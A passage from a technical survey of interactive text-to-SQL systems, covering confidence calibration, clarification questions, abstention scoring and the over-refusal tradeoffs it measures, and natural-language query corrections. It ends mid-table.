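A third method, dropout, runs the parser several times with different random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the probability of each choice varies. A system can also prompt a language model to judge whether its own query is right. However, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites a text-to-SQL study in which rescaling the model's probabilities worked better than this self-check.

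Calibration is the match between these confidence scores and how often the parser is right. If the true chance of error is 30% but the parser's confidence is 95%, the rule gives a greatest possible saving of 0.5 minutes, so the system doesn't ask. In the example with a reliable reply, not asking would lose the user half a minute on average. If the true chance of error is 5% but the parser estimates 30%, the system may ask a question that takes more time than even a perfect reply could save.

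A designer can correct for a parser that is always overconfident by raising the threshold, but only if the relationship between confidence and accuracy stays the same. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found that most of their models were fairly well calibrated on commands to a digital assistant but poorly calibrated on SQL, where calibration was worse for harder questions and queries. A threshold that works on easy questions may therefore fail on hard ones, where errors are most common. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to measure calibration again for each new parser and type of database.

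### How MISP asks about parts of a query

Yao, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing*, introduced MISP, the dialogue system that participants in later studies liked least. The version in Tian and colleagues' study asked multiple-choice questions, but the original asks yes-or-no questions while the parser is still writing the query. Here is how it might work on the pets database:

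1. *State.* The parser adds one component at a time, such as a column or a condition. The agent's state is the query so far, along with the parser's confidence in its choices. Suppose the parser has just chosen the column of last names with a probability of 0.55.
2. *Error detector.* The agent compares the latest probability with a threshold, such as 0.8. In another version, it uses dropout and checks whether the probability varies too much. Here 0.55 is below the threshold, so the agent asks.
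3. *Question generator.* A template turns the component into a question: "Does the system need to return information about 'last name'?"
4. *Update.* If the user says yes, the parser continues. If the user says no, the agent forbids that choice and the parser moves to its next best one, perhaps first names. The agent tries up to three alternatives. If the user rejects them all, it goes back to the original choice.

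MISP needs no training beyond the parser's. But it checks components one at a time, so it can miss errors in how they fit together. In the incorrect pets query, it might ask whether to return first names. The user would correctly say yes, and the query would still confuse the two Alices.

### DialSQL's multiple-choice questions

The earlier system *DialSQL* (Gur, Yavuz and colleagues, 2018) instead questions the user about a finished query. A separate neural network predicts what type of error the query contains, which segment is wrong, and what could replace it.

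For example, a user asks "What are the countries that joined the NATO before 2004?" and the parser writes a query that counts the countries that joined in 2004. DialSQL first asks whether the user wants the total number of results. When the user says no, it offers an average or all the results, and the user picks all the results. DialSQL then asks whether the joining date is 2004. When the user says no again, it offers "date of join is before 2004" and "date of invitation is before 2004".

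Choosing from such a list can settle in one turn what might take MISP several yes-or-no questions, and it shows users an alternative they may not have thought of. Users also have to read more, so the number of questions doesn't fully measure their effort.

DialSQL doesn't need the parser's probabilities, which is useful when a commercial model doesn't provide them. However, its network must be trained on examples of errors. Gur and colleagues made these by randomly altering correct queries, so they may not resemble the mistakes that parsers make.

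### Accuracy with simulated users

Both teams tested their systems on WikiSQL, a large collection of fairly simple questions, each about a single Wikipedia table. The simulated users could see the correct query and always answered according to it. SQLNet and SQLova are two parsers of the time.

| Parser and system | Query matches the reference | Result is right | Questions per query |
|---|---|---|---|
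| SQLNet alone | 61.5% | 68.1% | 0 |
| SQLNet with DialSQL | 69.0% | not given | 2.4 |
| SQLNet with MISP, threshold 0.8 | 72.9% | 77.9% | 1.1 |
| SQLNet with MISP, threshold 0.95 | 78.2% | 82.4% | 1.7 |
| SQLNet with MISP, asking about every part | 87.0% | 90.0% | 7.1 |
| SQLova alone | 79.7% | 85.3% | 0 |
| SQLova with MISP, threshold 0.8 | 88.0% | 91.4% | 0.5 |
| SQLova with MISP, threshold 0.95 | 91.2% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
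| SQLova with MISP, asking about every part | 95.5% | 97.4% | 6.5 |

MISP improved SQLNet more than DialSQL did and asked fewer questions. In this test, asking more questions always helped, but each additional question helped less. With SQLova, the questions MISP asked at a threshold of 0.8 raised the share of correct results by about 12 percentage points each. Raising the threshold to 0.95 added questions worth about 9 points each, and asking about every remaining part added questions worth only 0.6 points each. In the illustration, a question had to be worth ten points, so the questions at 0.8 would be worth asking, but those added at 0.95 would not.

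The choice of error detector also affects how many questions are wasted on parts of the query that are already right. With SQLova, at about 0.49 questions per query, 29% of the questions triggered by the probability detector were wasted in this way, compared with 50% for the dropout detector.

On Spider's harder questions, MISP raised the accuracy of a weak parser from 19% to 30%, but needed 3.9 questions per query. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of the probability detector's questions on Spider concerned errors that the dialogue couldn't fix. Sometimes the right choice was too far down the parser's list, and sometimes an earlier mistake had already ruled out a correct query. For example, if the parser has chosen the wrong column for a condition, no value for that condition will be right.

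### Accuracy with real users

Yao and colleagues then had three graduate students with only a rudimentary knowledge of SQL answer MISP's questions. For each parser, all three worked on the same 100 test questions and saw each test question and the column headings. Yao and colleagues couldn't include DialSQL because its code wasn't public.

| Parser | Alone | Simulated user | Real users | Questions per query, real users |
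|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLNet, right results | 66.0% | 81.0% | 71.7% | 1.5 |
| SQLova, right results | 89.0% | 95.0% | 88.0% | 0.5 |
| SyntaxSQLNet on Spider, matching queries | 18.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 2.6 |

With real users, the weaker parsers gained only about 40% as much as they did with simulated replies. The strongest parser, SQLova, got slightly worse results, although its share of matching queries rose from 83.0% to 83.7%. Both changes are too small to mean much, so there is no sign that the questions helped it.

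Yao and colleagues found that in 80% of the cases where students answered differently from the simulator, the test question was ambiguous or the reference query was wrong. One question was "name the city for kanjiža", and the students could not know that the table listed Kanjiža as an "Urban Settlement". When the students could see the table's contents and the correct SQL before they started, SQLova reached 93.7% accuracy.

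People who ask their own questions know what they mean but don't see the correct SQL first, so the figure for them is probably between 88.0% and 93.7%. Better parsers may also leave errors that users are less able to correct. If so, asking becomes less worthwhile as parsers improve, both because errors are rarer and because replies prevent a smaller share of them.

Researchers tested the four more recent methods below without real users. The results show how much correct replies could help, but not how often people would reply correctly.

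### Asking about the biggest difference between candidates

*Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* describes a method that compares whole candidate queries. A language model writes several candidates, each with a probability, and the system finds where they differ. It asks the user about the difference with the highest expected information gain, the measure APEL uses to choose its databases. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, rescales the remaining probabilities and repeats until one candidate passes a confidence threshold or no differences remain.

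The paper's example is "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales", with these candidates:

| Probability | Joined | Columns to show | Departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | After 1 January 2020 | All | Sales |
| 0.2 | After 1 January 2020 | ID and name | Sales |
| 0.2 | From 1 January 2021 | All | Sales |
| 0.2 | From 1 January 2021 | ID and name | Sales and marketing |

A question about departments would gain 0.72 bits, while questions about dates and columns would gain 0.97 bits each. Information gain therefore gives no reason to ask about dates before columns, even though the wrong year would produce the wrong list of people and a missing column would be a minor nuisance. A better system would also weigh the harm each kind of error does.

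For the main test, the researchers took 290 Spider questions on which the top candidate had a probability below 0.7. They simulated the user's replies from the reference answers. Their method got 76.6% of results right, compared with 73.4% for a version of information gain that ignored the candidates' probabilities, and 72.1% for asking about the most probable choice first. The lead over the next best method is nine of the 290 questions. The researchers claim that their method needs fewer interactions, but they don't report how many clarifying questions each method asked.

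On Spider 2.0, a harder collection, adding the method to four existing parsers raised each one's score by about three points, and the best went from 24.9% to 27.9%. As with APEL, the parser's candidates limit what the user's replies can achieve.

### Searching for a rival reading

AIR, from Yin and colleagues, uses several language-model agents to look for a second reading:

1. The Anchor agent writes the most likely reading in English and states its confidence that no other reading is reasonable. If its confidence is at least 0.95, the search ends.
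2. Otherwise, the Adversary agent gets the Anchor's reading and looks for a different one. AIR discards the new reading if the Adversary's confidence in it is below 0.5.
3. The Adversary repeats the search, avoiding the readings already found, until it finds no more or there are five in total.
4. Another agent writes SQL for each reading. AIR runs the queries and removes readings that give the same result.
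5. If at least two readings remain, a final agent uses their results to write the question.

Yin and colleagues compared AIR with IntentRL and with prompting the same model once for several readings, using 131 ambiguous and 309 clear questions from AMBROSIA. They scored the sets of readings with F1, which combines recall (the share of correct readings found) and precision (the share of proposed readings that were correct).

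| F1 score | AIR | IntentRL | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees only the schema | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Model sees the full database | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The schema-only result is useful for organizations that can't send their data to an outside model. With access to the full database, IntentRL had a higher F1 score, but AIR found all the right readings and no extras for 49% of questions, while IntentRL did so for 20%. Exact matches are a better measure than F1 for a system that asks questions, because an extra reading can cause a needless question. Nobody answered AIR's questions in this test, so the test doesn't show whether people would understand them.

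Yin and colleagues advise lowering the Adversary's threshold when a missed ambiguity would have serious consequences, because a miss may produce a wrong answer without warning, while a false alarm adds only one question. This agrees with the ask-or-answer rule, but the lower threshold helped little in their test. When AIR accepted every alternative instead of only those with confidence of at least 0.75, recall rose by one point and precision fell by more than five points.

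AIR also takes about 40 seconds per question, and the Adversary's search takes up more than half of that time. Users may therefore have to wait even when the system has nothing to ask them.

### When agents stop asking too soon

Some newer systems are agents that can explore the database and question the user in any order before they submit a query. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied how many questions such an agent should ask. They used Claude Opus 4.8 as both the agent and the simulated user, and generated the user's replies with Huo and colleagues' two-stage method. The 171 tasks came from BIRD-INTERACT and had an average of 3.6 marked gaps each.

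| What the agent does | Questions per task | Right results |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 22.8% |
| Follows an instruction to ask two questions | about 2 | 64.9% |
| Decides for itself | 2.3 | 74.3% |
| Follows an instruction to ask ten questions | 9.5 | 88.9% |

More questions clearly helped here, but about half of those in the last row had little obvious value. On average, 2.9 concerned noncritical details, and the simulated user couldn't answer another 1.8. Compared with letting the agent decide, each extra question added about two points of accuracy. At that rate, the extra questions would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer were about 50 times as bad as asking a question.

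Li and colleagues also told the agent to plan its questions in advance. It planned an average of 4.1 questions per task but asked only 3.3, because it often wrote the SQL after a few replies instead of asking the rest. Their method, PlanPool, prevents this by storing the planned questions outside the conversation. The agent explores the database and writes a ranked list of questions. It can then ask the next question, add a new one, or drop one that no longer matters, but it can't submit a query until the list is empty.

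On the 171 tasks, PlanPool averaged 4.2 questions per task and got 81.3% right, while the agent that only had instructions to plan got 79.5%. Compared with the agent that decided for itself, PlanPool gained nearly four percentage points per extra question.

On a second set of 225 tasks, the extra questions didn't improve accuracy at all. The last row of this table follows from the published figures:

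| | Agent decides for itself | PlanPool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Right, after asking about every gap | 31.6% | 48.0% |
| Right, with a gap left open | 35.6% | 19.1% |
| Wrong, with a gap left open | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| Wrong, after asking about every gap | 13.8% | 24.4% |

Li and colleagues argue that the second row matters because an agent that guesses correctly this time would fail a user who meant something else. That is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't explain the last row. In nearly a quarter of the tasks, the agent with PlanPool asked about every gap and still got the wrong result, even though Li and colleagues had kept only tasks it could solve when given all the clarifications in advance. As in *ABISS*, useful replies didn't guarantee a correct query.

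### Asking only if the reply can change the answer

*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) deals with uncertainty about the data as well as the question. In its example, a user asks for total revenue. Three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and a fourth order is pending, with no amount recorded. SQL skips missing values, so the total is $100 whether or not the query includes pending orders. If the missing amount is $50, the total is $150 with pending orders and $100 without them.

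AskWise could ask whether pending orders count, or ask for the missing amount. It decides like this:

1. It lists every combination of a possible reading and a possible repair to the data.
2. It runs the query for one combination at a time.
3. When two combinations differ in only one choice and give different answers, that choice matters, so AskWise may ask about it.
4. It drops the combinations that conflict with the reply.
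5. It stops when all the remaining combinations give the same answer.

If AskWise asks about pending orders first and the user wants only completed ones, the total is $100 whatever the missing amount is, so AskWise doesn't ask for it.

The main test had 120 yes-or-no tasks about sales data, each with 16 combinations. Each combination was treated as the true one in a separate trial, for a total of 1,920 trials, and a simulated user always answered truthfully. A baseline that asked nothing was wrong in 580 trials, or 30%. Another baseline asked all four possible questions every time and was always right, but 79% of its questions couldn't have changed the answer. AskWise was also always right and asked about 0.8 questions on average. It couldn't have been wrong in this test, because the true combination was always on its list.

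If we assume, for illustration, that a wrong answer wastes ten minutes and each question takes one, and we ignore computing time, the user would lose an average of 3.0 minutes per trial with no questions, 0.8 with AskWise, and 4.0 when asked everything. Under these assumptions, asking everything is worse than never asking, even though it always leads to the right answer.

AskWise can ask as soon as it finds a choice that matters, or keep running queries until it has proved which question is best. On average, waiting took 13.8 query runs instead of 13.2 and saved 0.025 questions. Liang and colleagues developed a mathematical bound for this proof; with a cruder bound, waiting took 14.9 runs. Waiting is worthwhile only if avoiding one question is worth about 25 extra query runs, which is likely when queries take milliseconds but not when they take minutes.

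Liang and colleagues also tested AIR's rule of removing a reading if it gives the same result as another on the current data. They took 1,206 pairs of valid queries from AmbiQT that returned the same result on the original databases, and swapped two values in one column. After the swap, 424 of the pairs (35%) returned different results. AIR would have treated each of these pairs as a single reading, so the user would never have learned that there was a choice. Because the swaps were artificial, the 35% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real databases.

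AskWise's simulation assumes that every question takes the user the same effort to answer. In the revenue example, the question about pending orders and the question about the missing amount therefore score equally. But users can say at once whether they want to include pending orders, while they might have to search through invoices to find the amount. If the system asks about pending orders first, users who want only completed orders never have to search.

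## Refusing to answer instead of guessing

A system may abstain for several reasons, as these invented requests to the pets database show:

| Request | Reason to refuse | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| "When did each student get their pet?" | The database has no dates | Say what is missing |
| "Email the cat owners about vaccinations" | A query can't send emails | Explain what the system does |
| "Find students who have both cat and dog pets" | The parser can't choose between two candidates | Admit the doubt, or ask |

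A better parser would still have to refuse the requests for dates and emails, but it could answer the one about cats and dogs. A bare "I can't answer that" doesn't tell users whether the limit is in the parser or the database, so they may keep rewording a question that the database can't answer. *ABISS* also separates questions that need a missing table, column or link from those that need only an outside rule that someone could supply, such as how to convert numerical grades to letters.

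### Matching every word

Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, describe PRECISE, a system that refuses any question it can't match to the database word by word. They call the questions it accepts "semantically tractable". In the basic definition, a question has to meet these conditions:

1. Its words divide into tokens, each a word or group of words that matches a table, a column or a value. Every word belongs to exactly one token, apart from words such as "the", which the system ignores.
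2. At least one token is a question word, such as "what" or "which".
3. Each token matches a different item in the database.
4. A token that names a column goes with a value from that column, and the grammar of the question connects the two.
5. A token that names a table goes with a column or value from that table, with the same grammatical connection.

Users can leave out column names. "French restaurants", for example, doesn't mention cuisine.

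One of the paper's examples is "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", for a table of jobs with columns for description, platform and company. "What" stands for the description, "Unix" is a platform, and "system" is a synonym for the platform column. "HP" appears in the database both as a company and as a platform. But each column can take only one value, so if "HP" were the platform, no column would be left for "Unix". PRECISE therefore treats "HP" as the company. If more than one reading remains, it asks the user to choose. For example, "Systems analyst jobs" could mean jobs with that title or analyst jobs in the area of systems.

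Popescu and colleagues prove that for any semantically tractable question, PRECISE finds all the valid matches and no others. The proof takes as given the lexicon, which lists the words for each database item, and the grammatical links between words. PRECISE builds the lexicon from the names in the database and a general dictionary of synonyms, and gets the grammatical links from a statistical parser trained on labelled sentences. Labelling enough sentences for each new database would be impractical, so in *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues propose "light re-training" of the parser instead.

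Even with a perfect lexicon and grammar, the guarantee doesn't cover what the user meant. Suppose the person who asked about HP jobs wanted jobs on HP computers that run Unix. The rule that settled the meaning of "HP" excludes that reading. Every word still has a match and only one reading is valid, so PRECISE lists jobs at the company HP without asking. The user gets a wrong answer without warning, but the theorem still holds because a match is "valid" if it satisfies the rules.

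Such cases seem to have been rare in the tests, which used several hundred questions for each of three databases. PRECISE accepted 77.5% of the questions about geography, 88% of those about jobs and 97% of those about restaurants. Every query it produced agreed with SQL an expert had written. It also made no mistakes on 70 new questions per database from graduate students. The databases were narrow and the questions fairly simple, so the result is weak evidence about larger databases.

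PRECISE refused "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because "neighborhood" wasn't in its vocabulary. It would have refused the question about students with a Siamese for the same reason, instead of returning an empty list. But it asked users to paraphrase every question it refused, even when no paraphrase could help. One such question was about the population density of major cities, but the database had densities only for states.

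### How sure is sure enough?

Modern parsers can produce a query for almost any input, so a system needs a reason to refuse other than failing to produce one. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage (the share of questions answered) and, if the confidence scores are informative, also lowers risk (the error rate among those answers).

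The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. If the query is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstention, only when

p > c / (1 + c)

For c = 1, the threshold is 0.5. For c = 10, it is 10/11, or about 0.91. The expected scores at three levels of confidence show the effect:

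| Probability that the query is right | Expected score, c = 1 | Expected score, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| 0.80 | +0.60 | −1.20 |
| 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.60 |

A query with an 80% chance of being right is worth running when c = 1 but not when c = 10. This rule, like the one for when to ask the user, works only if confidence is calibrated.

Some tests of abstention also award +1 for refusing an unanswerable question. If the question is unanswerable with probability u, abstaining has an expected score of u, and the threshold rises to (c + u)/(1 + c). For c = 1 and u = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.5.

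### Recognising questions that have no answer

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Did You Ask a Good Question?*, built TriageSQL to test whether a model can sort questions before a parser tries to translate them. Their baseline was RoBERTa, a language model of the time, which they trained for the task. The test set had 500 examples of each type:

| Type | Example | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
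| Small talk and opinions | "But they say they don't have any human side effects, hum!" | 88% |
| Missing information | "Which nation is Danilo Di Luca from?", with no column for nations | 45% |
| Ambiguous | "Who is the coach of UCLA?", with columns for two kinds of coach | 9% |
| Beyond ordinary SQL | "Who is the first away team on the chart?" | 92% |
| Answerable | "How many drivers are there?" | 82% |

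The average F1 score was 0.60. Only 39% of the inputs that the model labelled answerable were actually answerable. It did best on inputs that didn't resemble database questions, and much worse when it had to detect that a column was missing or that two columns fitted. Zhang and colleagues created many of the questions with missing information by deleting the relevant columns. They also deleted irrelevant columns from some answerable examples, so that a model couldn't succeed just by detecting an incomplete schema. In a separate comparison, including these altered answerable examples cut the F1 score for missing information from 0.74 to 0.49.

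*EHRSQL* (2023) took its questions from a poll of more than two hundred people at a Korean university hospital about what they would ask of patient records, and kept those that turned out to be ambiguous or outside the schema. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, note that simple filters could catch most of these, so they added harder ones for a competition, including questions about columns that don't exist. The test had 934 answerable and 233 unanswerable questions.

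The organisers scored each team with penalties of 0, 10 and 1,167, the number of questions. The differences between a team's scores reveal how many wrong answers it gave, and from that one can work out how many answerable questions it refused:

| Team | Wrong answers | Answerable questions refused | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 10 | Score, c = 1,167 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 8 | 130 | 88.2 | 81.3 | −712 |
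| PromptMind | 9 | 194 | 82.6 | 74.9 | −817 |
| AIRI NLP | 29 | 334 | 68.9 | 44.0 | −2,831 |
| Saama Technologies | 20 | 526 | 53.2 | 36.1 | −1,947 |
| Project PRIMUS | 849 | 153 | 14.1 | −713 | −84,886 |
| Refusing everything | 0 | 934 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The top four of the eight teams kept their order at every penalty. Among the other four, Saama overtook AIRI at the highest penalty because it made fewer mistakes, although it refused more than half of the answerable questions. No team beat a system that refuses everything at that penalty, because a single mistake outweighed all the right answers. The highest penalty corresponds to a threshold of 99.9%, so it mostly tests whether a system makes any mistakes.

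### When a penalty reverses the ranking

The scoring method comes from Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, who tested it on four collections with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. One collection, ATIS, concerns flights and has 476 of each. The counts below follow from the published scores for GPT-3.5, except that the last two columns for "Answers everything" are calculated from the counts:

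| What the system does | Right queries run | Wrong queries run | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 388 | 564 | 40.8 | −551.7 |
| Refuses if GPT-4o finds the question unanswerable | 376 | 87 | 88.9 | −2.5 |
| Answers only if five attempts agree | 164 | 24 | 66.2 | 41.0 |
| Refuses if GPT-4o objects to the question or the SQL | 43 | 3 | 54.5 | 51.4 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

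Checking only the question stopped 470 of the 476 unanswerable questions and lost just 12 right answers. Checking the SQL as well removed most of the remaining mistakes but also nearly all the right answers. With no penalty, the system that checked only the question scored highest by a wide margin, but with a penalty of c = 10 it did worse than refusing everything.

The system with both checks scored highest at c = 10 largely because it got credit for refusing unanswerable questions. Across all the methods and collections, only one other result at c = 10 exceeded 50, and it came from a system that ran a single correct query on Spider and refused everything else. Lee and colleagues treat any score above zero as deployable, which would include a system that never answers, so coverage should be reported with the score.

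The two checks also missed some errors. For the question "What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows?", the parser returned the average attendance, 1326.4, although the database contained no capacity data. PRECISE would probably have refused because "capacity" had no match. Language models handle far more varied wording, but they can skip a word that changes the meaning.

### A statistical guarantee for part of the query

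*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RTS, a system that can stop a parser before it writes any SQL. RTS monitors schema linking, the step in which a language model lists the tables and columns that the query needs. It trains small classifiers on the model's internal activity to detect the token where the list goes wrong. It doesn't rely on the model's token probabilities because, once the model has been trained for this step, they are close to 1 whether its choice is right or wrong.

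A method called conformal prediction turns the classifiers' scores into a guarantee. Here is how it would work with one classifier and a target of 90%:

1. Take 99 tokens that the classifier hasn't trained on and whose labels, "error" or "no error", are known.
2. For each token, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true label from 1. The result measures how badly the classifier did.
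3. Sort the 99 results and use the 90th smallest as a limit.
4. For a new token, calculate the same measure for each label and keep the labels within the limit. This may leave one label, both or neither.
5. Stop if "error" is among them.

If the new token comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it falls within the limit and the classifier keeps the true label. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but a poor classifier will often keep both labels and stop the parser needlessly. RTS combines five classifiers, which lowers the guarantee to 80% in the worst case.

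The guarantee covers the choice of tables and columns, not the finished query. The right and wrong pets queries use the same tables and columns, so RTS could work perfectly and the user would still get the wrong names. On BIRD, a small model given the correct tables and columns still got only 66% of its queries right.

The guarantee is also an average over tokens. Most tokens contain no error, so a detector could meet the target while missing most of the errors. In the tests, RTS detected a larger share of errors than the target required, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

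The other condition is exchangeability, which means the new cases and the calibration cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. A new database, or users who phrase things differently, could violate this condition. Chen and colleagues mention a variant with a looser bound for such changes, but in their experiments they assume that test questions resemble the training questions. RTS also needs access to the model's internal activity, which commercial models usually don't provide.

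For the choice of tables on BIRD, the results were:

| Method | Exactly right when the system continues | Stopped, would have been wrong | Stopped, would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops | 79.7% | 0% | 0% |
| RTS | 98.9% | 19.1% | 12.8% |
| RTS, with a second model that can overrule it | 90.8% | 10.9% | 2.2% |

RTS continued with 68% of questions and almost always had the right tables for them, but 40% of its stops were unnecessary. The second model prevented most of these but let many errors through.

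### How often current models answer anyway

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, tested 16 language models, including several from 2026, on 1,800 flawed questions and the 1,800 Spider and BIRD questions from which they had made them. Some of the flawed questions contradict themselves or need information that the database lacks. Others are ambiguous, or ask for something SQL can't do. The models received three versions of the instructions:

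| Instruction | Flaws recognised | SQL written for original questions |
|---|---|---|
| Write SQL for the question | 32% | 99% |
| The question may contain errors, so assess it first | 67% | 90% |
| The question is flawed, so examine it critically | 93% | 52% |

With the ordinary instruction, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised only 49% of the flaws, up from 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 42%, up from 26% for GPT-5.4. When models missed a flaw, they usually filled the gap with an assumption. For example, if a question mentions a "person with id 5" and the database has no table of people, a model may use the table of actors without saying so.

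Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are flawed, and models refuse any question they judge to be flawed. Replacing the ordinary instruction with the mild warning would stop about 35 more flawed questions and block 76 more valid ones. That is worthwhile if answering a flawed question does more than about twice as much harm as refusing a valid one. Telling the model outright that the question is flawed would stop another 26 flawed questions but block another 342 valid ones. At 13 valid questions blocked for each flawed one stopped, this wouldn't be worthwhile even if answering a flawed question did 10 times as much harm. Models responded very differently to this last instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still wrote SQL for 94% of the original questions, while the largest Qwen3.5 model did so for 0.4%.

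How often models recognised a flawed question depended as much on the kind of flaw as on the instruction. With the mild warning, they recognised 97% of self-contradictory questions and 90% of requests beyond SQL, but only 59% of cases with part of the schema missing and 24% of ambiguous questions. RoBERTa also did worst on ambiguous questions in 2020. A clarification question would be a better response to these than a refusal.

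Another language model wrote most of the flawed questions, and people then reviewed them, so they may be easier or harder than the flawed questions users ask. Lin and colleagues also treat every original question as valid. Some Spider questions are not valid, such as the one about which recording company was founded earliest, so a few of the apparent false alarms were probably justified.

### What refusals cost

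One objection to abstention is that a cautious system will refuse too often to be usable. This was true of the GPT-3.5 system with both checks, which ran a query for only 46 of the 476 answerable questions about flights. DidYouMean's confidence threshold also blocked about half of the correct programs in its study.

But the winner of the EHRSQL competition refused only 14% of the answerable questions. It answered about 800 of the 934 correctly, and only about 1% of the queries it ran were wrong. The conditions were favourable, because 100 of the 134 question templates in the test had also appeared in training. The team also trained the model further on the model's own guesses about the test questions, which might not be possible in a live system. Still, the result shows that a system can make few errors and remain useful if it can distinguish its correct queries from its wrong ones.

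A system can also ask the user for help instead of refusing. When RTS detects a likely error, it can ask whether a particular table or column is relevant, and then continue. With this help, a small parser got 64.7% of BIRD questions right, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method using the same model.

Chen and colleagues tested such questions on ten undergraduates who had never used SQL and ten students who knew it. With the beginners' answers, the system chose exactly the right tables for 96.2% of the queries and the right columns for 93.3%, only two or three percentage points lower than with the experienced students' answers. On the hardest queries, the beginners' accuracy in judging columns fell to 89%. The questions showed the schema as database code, so a plain description of each column might have helped.

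## Correcting a query in ordinary words

A system asks a question or refuses to answer when it is uncertain. If it is confident but wrong, the user has to point out the error without being asked. A correction is information from the user about what is wrong with a query the system has already shown.

Suppose a user asks the pets database for "the full names of all students, oldest first", and the system explains its query as "find the first name of students, ordered by age from lowest to highest". The missing information could reach the system like this:

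| What the user does | What the user types |
|---|---|
| Answers a clarification question | "Oldest first", after the system asks about the order |
| Rephrases the request | "List every student's first and last name, starting with the oldest" |
| Corrects the query | "Find last name, and put the oldest first" |

A rephrased request makes sense on its own, but it doesn't identify which part of the first query was wrong. A correction is shorter and leaves the rest of the query unchanged, but the system has to interpret it together with the query and the original question.

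### What people wrote in SPLASH

The ten crowd workers who caught over 99% of wrong queries for Elgohary and colleagues also wrote corrections for those queries. These corrections make up SPLASH, a dataset for training and testing systems that repair a query immediately. An earlier project, *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (2019), used such corrections to retrain the parser instead.

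The wrong queries were real mistakes by a parser called Seq2Struct. The researchers trained it on 80% of Spider's training questions, ran it on the other 20%, and kept the queries that didn't match the reference query. Three rounds of this produced 3,183 wrong queries. Another 1,192 were lower-ranked candidates that the parser had come close to choosing.

The workers saw each query as a list of steps. For a query about the most common web browser, step 1 counts the rows for each browser's ID, and step 2 finds the ID and name with the largest count. The steps came from 57 templates that cover 85% of Spider's queries. The dataset leaves out queries that fit no template, which probably include some of the hardest to explain.

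The instructions asked for at most 15 words that described the change, not a rewritten list of steps. Workers who didn't know how to fix a mistake could just say what was wrong. Other workers then reworded the corrections for variety, which brought the total to 9,314. The researchers sorted a sample of 200 by how much of the repair each one described:

| Type | Share | What the user wanted | What the query did | Correction |
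|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.5% | Types of school that have two schools | Found types with two or more | "You should not use greater than." |
| Partial | 13.5% | Names of races held in 2009–2011 | Looked for countries in a table of circuits | "You should use races table." |
| Paraphrase | 5.0% | Zip codes and dates with a maximum temperature of at least 80 | Used the minimum temperature and left out the date | "Find date, zip code whose max temperature f greater than or equals 80." |

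Partial corrections and paraphrases were most common when a query had several errors. Even the "complete" example has to be read with the question, because "not greater than" could mean exactly two schools or at most two.

The best model in 2020 fixed 25.2% of the test queries, compared with an "estimated human accuracy" of 81.5%, which is just the share of corrections in the sample that were complete. Nobody tested whether people could repair the queries from the corrections. A person might have worked out the rest of the races query from the question, or misread a correction that the researchers considered complete.

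The model did use the workers' words, since its accuracy fell to 5.6% when the researchers shuffled the corrections so that they no longer matched the queries. Replacing rejected queries with the parser's second choice fixed 11.9% of them, so knowing that the user had rejected a query was of some use even without an explanation.

### Editing the query instead of rewriting it

Most corrections describe a few changes, so Elgohary, Meek and colleagues (2021), in *NL-EDIT*, trained a model to write a list of edits instead of a new query. Each edit adds or removes one item in one clause. For the request for students' full names, it would work like this:

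1. The parser has written `SELECT fname FROM student ORDER BY age ASC`, and the user types "Find last name, and put the oldest first".
2. The model reads the correction, the explanation, the question and the schema together. It reads the explanation in place of the SQL because users tend to borrow the explanation's words.
3. It links "last name" to the column `lname`. The phrase could mean that the last name should replace the first name, but the question asks for full names, so the model should add the column.
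4. It writes three edits: add `lname` to `SELECT`, remove ascending age from `ORDER BY`, and add descending age to `ORDER BY`.
5. An ordinary program applies the edits, which gives `SELECT fname, lname FROM student ORDER BY age DESC`.

No edit mentions the `student` table, so that part of the query can't change by accident.

To get more training data, the researchers broke correct queries with up to four random edits and used templates to describe how to reverse the edits. These 50,000 artificial examples raised accuracy on SPLASH from 35.0% to 41.2%. The scoring ignored the values in conditions, so a query for cats instead of dogs could still count as correct.

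A version of NL-EDIT that was not given the users' corrections still fixed 19.8% of the queries, because the parser repeated some mistakes. Nearly half of NL-EDIT's success therefore didn't depend on users explaining the error. Someone would still have to notice the error, though, because the test included only wrong queries.

The researchers also collected corrections for three stronger parsers and used NL-EDIT without retraining it:

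| Parser | Wrong queries fixed | Parser's accuracy alone | Accuracy with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
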